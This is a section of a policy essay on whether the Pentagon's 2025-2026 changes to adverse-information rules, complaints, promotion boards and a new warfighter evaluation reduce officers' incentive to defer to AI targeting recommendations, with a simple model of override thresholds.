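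## Whether changes to records, promotion and review can remove the incentive

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told several hundred generals and admirals at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2025 that he was ending zero-defect culture. He said officers in a risk-averse culture "execute not to lose instead of to win" (Hegseth, 2025, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Addresses General and Flag Officers at Quantico*). He promised that leaders would no longer "pay for earnest mistakes" throughout their careers. He also asked for "more AI in everything", but he didn't say what should happen to an officer who takes a risk by rejecting the software's advice.

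### What the orders changed

The memos that accompanied the speech, in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025), are narrower than the speech. (Department of War is Hegseth's new name for the Defense Department.) One memo gave officials 45 days, until mid-November 2025, to revise the policy on adverse information. The new policy had to set "preponderance of the evidence" as the minimum standard, so that an allegation would count only if it was more likely true than not. It also had to reinforce a ten-year limit on old material and stop promotion boards from considering the same information at successive promotions, "except as required by law".

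A higher standard of proof helps an officer who faces a doubtful accusation, but it does little for one who made an honest and obvious mistake. If a log shows that a major rejected a recommended target and the target then fired on an American base, nobody will dispute the facts. The major needs superiors to forgive the mistake, and a higher standard of proof doesn't require them to.

The ban on repeat consideration seems more useful because it would keep a finding from counting against an officer twice, but the exception may cover most cases. The statute that requires boards to receive adverse information covers "any credible information of an adverse nature" (govinfo), and Hegseth can't override it with a memo. "Credible" may also be a lower standard than the one he chose. Under a definition that the U.S. Army (2025) adopted that spring for its own investigations, information can be credible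 without a preponderance of the evidence to support it.

NGAUS, the National Guard's association, had already described the ten-year limit in a notice about Army boards, with an exception for serious crimes. The limit is also long enough that a Marine who errs in the eighth year of service will normally face the board for major, and probably the one for lieutenant colonel, before it applies.

Other memos dealt with complaints. Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside the forces, must decide within seven duty days whether a complaint is credible, then close it or investigate. They must treat most complaints about events more than a year old as not credible. Commanders must finish their own investigations within 30 days. An open investigation should no longer block a promotion by itself, except in limited circumstances. Hegseth also told the services to replace anonymous complaints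 of discrimination with confidential ones.

Some of these changes have happened. On the day of the speech, Hegseth cancelled part of a 2021 policy that had sent more officers than the law required through a second review when adverse information surfaced late. Days earlier, the Army had acted on its own to let commanders lift the career freeze on soldiers under investigation, except for serious offences such as sexual misconduct and domestic violence, according to Task & Purpose's *Soldiers under misconduct investigation won’t see careers stall under new Army policy*. The Army ended anonymous discrimination reports about ten months after the speech, and its commanders can now dismiss complaints more easily, according to Nieberg's *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints* (2026).

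The status of the adverse information policy, the part that bears most directly on an officer's honest mistakes, is much less clear. No public announcement seems to confirm that the Pentagon issued the revision, on time or later, so an officer deciding today whether to override an AI tool's recommendation can't safely assume that the new rules apply.

Finishing the revision would not fix a problem that Kidder, Miller and colleagues found in an earlier version of the policy. The same behaviour could count as adverse information for one officer and not for another, depending on how their superiors responded. A colonel who talks through a failed override in private creates no record, but one who orders an investigation may create a finding that a board will read.

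### Who gains from forgiveness

Supporters of the changes can point to some persuasive examples. Complaints about Brigadier General Jonathan Howerton's leadership of the White House Military Office began in January 2020. Investigators interviewed 39 people and took almost three years to conclude that he had cursed at work, made a lewd gesture with a replica artillery round and charged some official expenses to the wrong card. The Army only reprimanded him verbally, but he had lost his promotion because of the delay, and he retired. Winkie, in *Hegseth wants leaders like Gen. Patton*, also cites the head of the Army's law school, who wrote in 2020 that people can use complaints to take revenge for fair discipline. Robert Capovilla, a lawyer who represents soldiers, told Task & Purpose that some of his clients won their cases but had fallen too far behind to compete for promotion.

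A deadline would have helped Howerton, but his case concerned his conduct towards staff, and most of the other cases supporters cite also involve accusations of misconduct. These cases are poor evidence that the changes would help someone who made a defensible but wrong decision about a target.

The main objection is that the same rules will protect leaders who deserve punishment. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Winkie that the theory behind the changes was sound and that many officers supported it. But he worried that the changes would permit abuses rather than protect good-faith errors, and pointed to Hegseth's past advocacy for troops accused of war crimes. House Oversight Democrats wrote to Hegseth objecting to the changes to investigations. Hegseth has said that he will still enforce the rules against racism and sexual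 harassment, and ABC News' *No more walking on eggshells* (2025) notes that he can't change the underlying military law without Congress. At the time of the speech, the Pentagon's inspector general was investigating Hegseth over his handling of classified material.

This objection also applies to the use of AI. Suppose a colonel humiliates any staff officer who questions the software. Making complaints riskier would give the colonel more freedom at the expense of some of the staff's protection. The German experiment on managers suggests that people make more defensive decisions when speaking up feels unsafe, so leniency towards commanders could make their subordinates more cautious. Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, supports giving commanders discretion over career freezes but wants them to record their reasons in a database that somebody reviews. This would take few resources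 and would show whether commanders were forgiving honest mistakes or protecting friends.

Cancian's other criticism, which is harder for Hegseth to answer, is that evaluation reports and promotion boards contribute more to the zero-defect mentality than the rules on adverse information do. An officer with a second chance still competes against people with perfect records, and board members usually spend no more than a few minutes on a file. Raters can also ruin an officer's chances of promotion with faint praise. Winkie reports that officers call phrases such as "performs capably" velvet daggers, because they signal mediocrity without giving the officer any right to contest them. A senior rater who resented an override could write one of these phrases without breaking any of the new rules.

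### A wargame before the first star

The Pentagon has also started to change what promotion boards see. On 28 May 2026 Anthony Tata, its personnel chief, ordered a new test for officers seeking promotion to one-star general or admiral, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon creates ‘Joint Warfighting Evaluation’ for general and admiral promotions*. Hegseth announced it on 22 September as the Joint Warfighter Evaluation. Officers must make decisions about a military problem, and the test supplements the existing process.

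Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) reported the formats the same day. The formats come from internal plans that Fox News had reviewed and the Pentagon had not confirmed. Details of the Joint Staff's version come from Anews, which cites documents obtained by The Hill.

| Version | Officers | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Army | About 900 colonels | Remote written assessment, then a digital wargame |
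| Air Force | About 1,330 colonels | Two-hour online analysis, then a one-hour interactive simulation |
| Space Force | About 125 officers | Similar to the Air Force's |
| Navy | About 308 captains | Three-hour written assessment and a two- to three-hour wargame, in person at the Naval War College |
| Marine Corps | Up to 175 colonels | Eight-hour remote evaluation on an AI-enabled platform, with written work and situational-judgment tests |
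| Joint Staff | 50 to 60 students at the Joint Forces Staff College | Written analysis, then an in-person, AI-enabled phase in Norfolk, Virginia |

In some versions, an AI-powered adversary will respond to the officer's moves. That tests whether an officer can beat an AI opponent, which is a different skill from knowing when to distrust an AI on the officer's own side. Neither Military Times nor Anews reports that officers will receive AI recommendations they can reject, and neither reports whether the Marine platform will also grade the answers. If software does the grading, officers will have a strong reason to learn which answers it scores highly.

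Little else about the scoring is public. Stuart Scheller, the Pentagon adviser leading the effort, said that performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion and that Hegseth had not decided how much the new score would count. The first tests are expected to run from February to June 2027, before that summer's boards, and the Pentagon will then decide how to change them. When Task & Purpose asked about a separate order from Hegseth to make joint warfighting ability a criterion for promotion, an official replied that no new metrics were available.

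The evaluation could help an officer whose file has a blemish, because it gives the board evidence that doesn't come from a senior rater. But the captains and majors who do much of the daily work with Maven can take it only after several promotions based on the old reports. A colonel might also see the wargame as one more place where a visible mistake could end a career, and avoid risks.

The Army's recent experience suggests that such tests can also be dropped. In January 2025 the Army made its Command Assessment Program permanent, according to the U.S. Army's *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program* (2025). By that September, Winkie reports, officials had decided to end the event that assessed future battalion commanders, which included a fitness test and a psychological assessment. Hegseth complained at Quantico that psychological assessments had favoured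 conformists. An officer planning a twenty-year career can't count on such a test, because it may be gone by the time he or she is considered for promotion.

The Army is piloting a different promotion model that might reach junior officers sooner. Boards have traditionally considered officers mainly alongside others from the same year group. The pilot gives them more flexibility and "reduces the up-or-out pressure", according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches ‘adaptive promotion model’ pilot for officers*. If being passed over once mattered less, officers would lose less from either kind of mistake.

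### Officers taken off the lists

While the Pentagon was telling officers to take risks, Hegseth was removing some who had done well under the existing system. In March 2026, NPR's *Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers* reported that he had blocked at least six promotions to one-star rank. Four of the officers were in the Army, two Black men and two women. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll had refused for months to remove those four from a list of about three dozen, according to a New York Times report summarised in The New Republic's *Hegseth Broke Protocol to Block Women’s and Black Officers’ Promotion*.

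Later reports gave higher numbers. NBC News, quoted in The UnPopulist's *Hegseth Blocks Merit-Based Promotion of Women and Minority Servicemembers*, counted more than a dozen Black and female senior officers whose promotions Hegseth had moved to block or delay. AlterNet's *Former military leaders tear into Trump Pentagon’s promotion scandal* cites a New York Times report that nine officers were removed from Navy lists. Three were women and two were Black men, and all nine had taken part in pro-diversity initiatives. These counts may overlap, and most of the reporting relies on unnamed officials.

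Hegseth has also dismissed many senior officers, including the previous chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff. By July 2026 Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, had criticised him for firing more than two dozen and called the news "deeply troubling".

The Pentagon rejects the charge of bias. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the reports of blocked promotions "fake news" and told NPR that promotions went to those who had earned them. Hegseth said at Quantico that he had fired officers because it was nearly impossible to change a culture with the people who had created it or benefited from it, and that his approach when in doubt was to "follow your gut". He compared his programme with George Marshall's reforms before the Second World War. If the officers he removed were the timid ones, their departure could help bold subordinates, because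 a captain's chances of promotion depend on having bosses who tolerate mistakes.

But boards had already approved the officers on the promotion lists, and officials told NBC that none of those removed was under investigation. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, said that removing the four Army officers would be illegal if the reports were accurate. *Hegseth Removes Black and Female Officers From Promotion List*, an analysis from GIWPS, a Georgetown institute on women and security, calls the intervention a break with norms that protect promotions from politics. The UnPopulist describes a purge that secures "unquestioned obedience". The critics think officers now have to fear displeasing the leadership as well as making mistakes.

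No public report connects any of these removals with AI, and they are poor evidence that an officer who overrides Maven will lose a promotion. An infantry captain might reasonably conclude that the dispute concerns generals and diversity programmes. Still, officers learned from the removals that a clean file and a board's approval may not be enough, and that the reason for a removal may never be made public. Hegseth has made AI one of his main causes, so an officer who keeps rejecting its advice could easily worry about looking like an opponent, even if nobody in the chain of command thinks so.

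This is a fear of disagreeing, whether or not the officer turns out to be right, so it differs from the fear of error.

### General leniency and equal treatment

The model of Hay's argument shows why the difference matters. In the model, D is the harm to an officer's career from wrongly overriding the tool, F is the career harm from wrongly following it, H is the harm to the mission from either error, and K is the penalty for any override. If D is 5, F is 1 and K is 0, an officer who considers only their own career follows the tool until they are 83 percent sure that it is wrong. An officer who also cares about the mission (H = 4) follows it until they are 64 percent sure.

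If superiors halved the penalty for every mistake, D would fall to 2.5 and F to 0.5. The purely self-interested officer would behave as before, because D/(D + F) would still be 0.83. The officer who also cares about the mission would move only from 64 to 59 percent. Equal penalties would bring both officers to 50 percent, even if total punishment stayed the same.

| What superiors do | D | F | K | Line for an officer who also cares about the mission (H = 4) | Line for an officer who cares only about career |
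|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame failed overrides more | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Halve both penalties | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Halve only the penalty for failed overrides | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Treat both errors alike | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treat both errors alike but resent overrides | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Halve both penalties but resent overrides | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.77 | Always follows |

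The fifth row is the most discouraging. Even if a service persuaded every senior rater to treat the two errors identically, a superior's modest dislike of overrides would put officers back where they started. Reducing both penalties can make things slightly worse. If K is 3, halving them raises the line from 0.857 to 0.864, because the superior's displeasure becomes a larger share of what the officer has to fear.

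Hegseth's changes to records mostly lower D and F together, as does the Army's promotion pilot. The Joint Warfighter Evaluation would do the same if it gives boards something else to consider. If the new score reduced the weight of the old reports by a fifth, and both career costs fell by a fifth as a result, the line would move from 0.64 to 0.63. These changes might still be worth making, since leniency could encourage officers to report problems or try a bold plan. The model can't capture those benefits because it includes only two choices. But equal treatment does much more than leniency to keep officers from deferring to an approved tool.

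Superiors could also equalize treatment by being harsher. If they raised F to 5 and left D alone, the line would again be 0.50. That would remove the reason to prefer following over overriding, but frightened officers might hide errors or pass every decision upward, as Kissel saw commanders and subordinates do in the 1990s.

### Proposals aimed at the override itself

One proposal is for reviewers to judge a decision on what the officer knew at the time and ignore how it turned out. Admiral Crowe did much of this when he reviewed the Vincennes case, and the generals who recommended no punishment after the Kabul strike seem to have reasoned similarly. This approach takes investigators time and requires a reliable record of what was on the officer's screen.

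But the officer also knew what the tool had recommended, and a reviewer may treat that recommendation as a good reason for following the tool and as a warning ignored by an officer who overrode it. Suppose this standard excuses 80 percent of the blame for wrongly following, so that F falls from 1 to 0.2, and 40 percent of the blame for wrongly overriding, so that D falls from 5 to 3. The mission-minded officer's line barely moves, from 0.64 to 0.63, but the self-interested officer now follows the tool until 94 percent sure that it is wrong. A reform that sounds fair could therefore strengthen the incentive to defer.

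Reviewers could guard against this by first reading the case without the software's recommendation or the outcome. They would write down which choices a competent officer could have made, given the intelligence, the time available and the rules of engagement, before learning what the software had proposed. This would be awkward when the software had also assembled the intelligence, as Maven does, and no service appears to have tried it. But a service could easily test it on old exercise records before using it in reviews that affect careers.

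Under a more direct approach, an officer who overrode the tool and wrote down a sensible reason at the time would not receive a bad report just because the tool turned out to be right. This would lower D without changing F, which moves the line in the right direction. Lowering D to 1 would bring the line to 0.50. Removing D altogether while F stayed at 1 would bring it to 0.44, and officers would start rejecting advice that was more likely right than wrong.

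A rule that protected every override of an AI tool would protect bad ones too, and most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse when they overrode their algorithm. Protecting only "reasoned" overrides is meant to exclude the bad ones, but that is difficult when an officer has a minute to type the reason. Kentucky's judges could reject a recommendation by citing "flight risk", and staff at a busy headquarters would soon find a stock phrase of their own. Having to write a reason also slightly penalizes overriding, unless people who accept a recommendation have to write one as well.

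The protection would also be easy to evade. A senior rater can withhold the top mark without mentioning the override, and nothing in the Army's regulation would reveal the connection. When an officer is relieved for cause, another officer sometimes has to review the report. An officer whose mark dropped soon after a disputed override could be allowed to request a similar review by someone outside the rating chain. These reviews would take senior officers' time and annoy raters, who value their discretion. None of the services seems to have adopted such a protection for overrides of AI tools, so nobody knows how often officers would use it or whether requesting a review would hurt them.

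Commands could also report AI errors the way they report mishaps, as CSET recommends. The responsible AI officer that CSET has also proposed would be well placed to collect the reports. If they showed that a tool was wrong about one in four buildings of a certain kind, an officer who rejected such a target could cite them, and an officer who approved it would find it harder to claim that nobody could have known. The reports could therefore lower D and raise F without changing the promotion rules.

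Reporting works only if the reports reach the people making decisions, and the analyst's 2019 note on the Minab site did not reach them. It also requires staff. The armed forces have long investigated aircraft accidents, but there is little public evidence that they have an equivalent process for AI recommendations.

Officers would also have to feel safe filing the reports. Hegseth's orders on complaints cover complaints about people, not software, but an officer who has watched the Army end anonymous reporting may not notice the distinction. A report that the command's favourite tool keeps failing would be unwelcome, and the responsible AI officer would probably be rated by the commander who wanted the tool to succeed. An AI officer rated by someone outside the command would find it easier to pass the report on.

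Hay's proposal for experiments at the Army's combat training centres could extend beyond measuring automation bias. Exercise staff could plant wrong recommendations in the software and see who caught them. Commanders could then watch a good override and praise it in front of the staff. That could reduce K, which rules about paperwork hardly affect. The West Point and Australian experiments included wrong advice but no superior who favoured the tool. Planting wrong recommendations in a large exercise while real senior raters watch does not seem to have a public precedent.

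Planting errors in the AI tools used in exercises would take up expensive exercise time, and someone would have to build convincing errors into classified software. If the exercise tools fail constantly, officers will learn to distrust a real tool that works well. If they fail about as rarely as the real tool does, a single exercise may contain only one or two errors, too few to judge an individual officer reliably.

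Scoring officers on raw accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose an exercise gives an officer 20 recommendations, of which 4 are wrong. An officer who approves everything gets 16 right, or 80 percent, despite adding nothing to the machine's advice. An officer who catches 3 of the 4 errors but wrongly rejects 3 of the 16 good recommendations also gets 80 percent. If the exercise instead averages the share of good recommendations accepted and the share of bad ones rejected, the first officer scores 50 percent and the second scores 78 percent.

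Neither score accounts for how serious each mistake is. Wrongly approving a strike on a school is far worse than losing a truck, so exercise staff would have to decide in advance how much each mistake counts, and officers should know those weights. The Joint Warfighter Evaluation would be an obvious place to try this. It will have nearly 3,000 senior officers make decisions under time pressure, and the Pentagon already expects to revise it after the first cycle. Adding an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong would show colonels that correctly overriding it can help their promotion files, but captains and majors most need to believe this.
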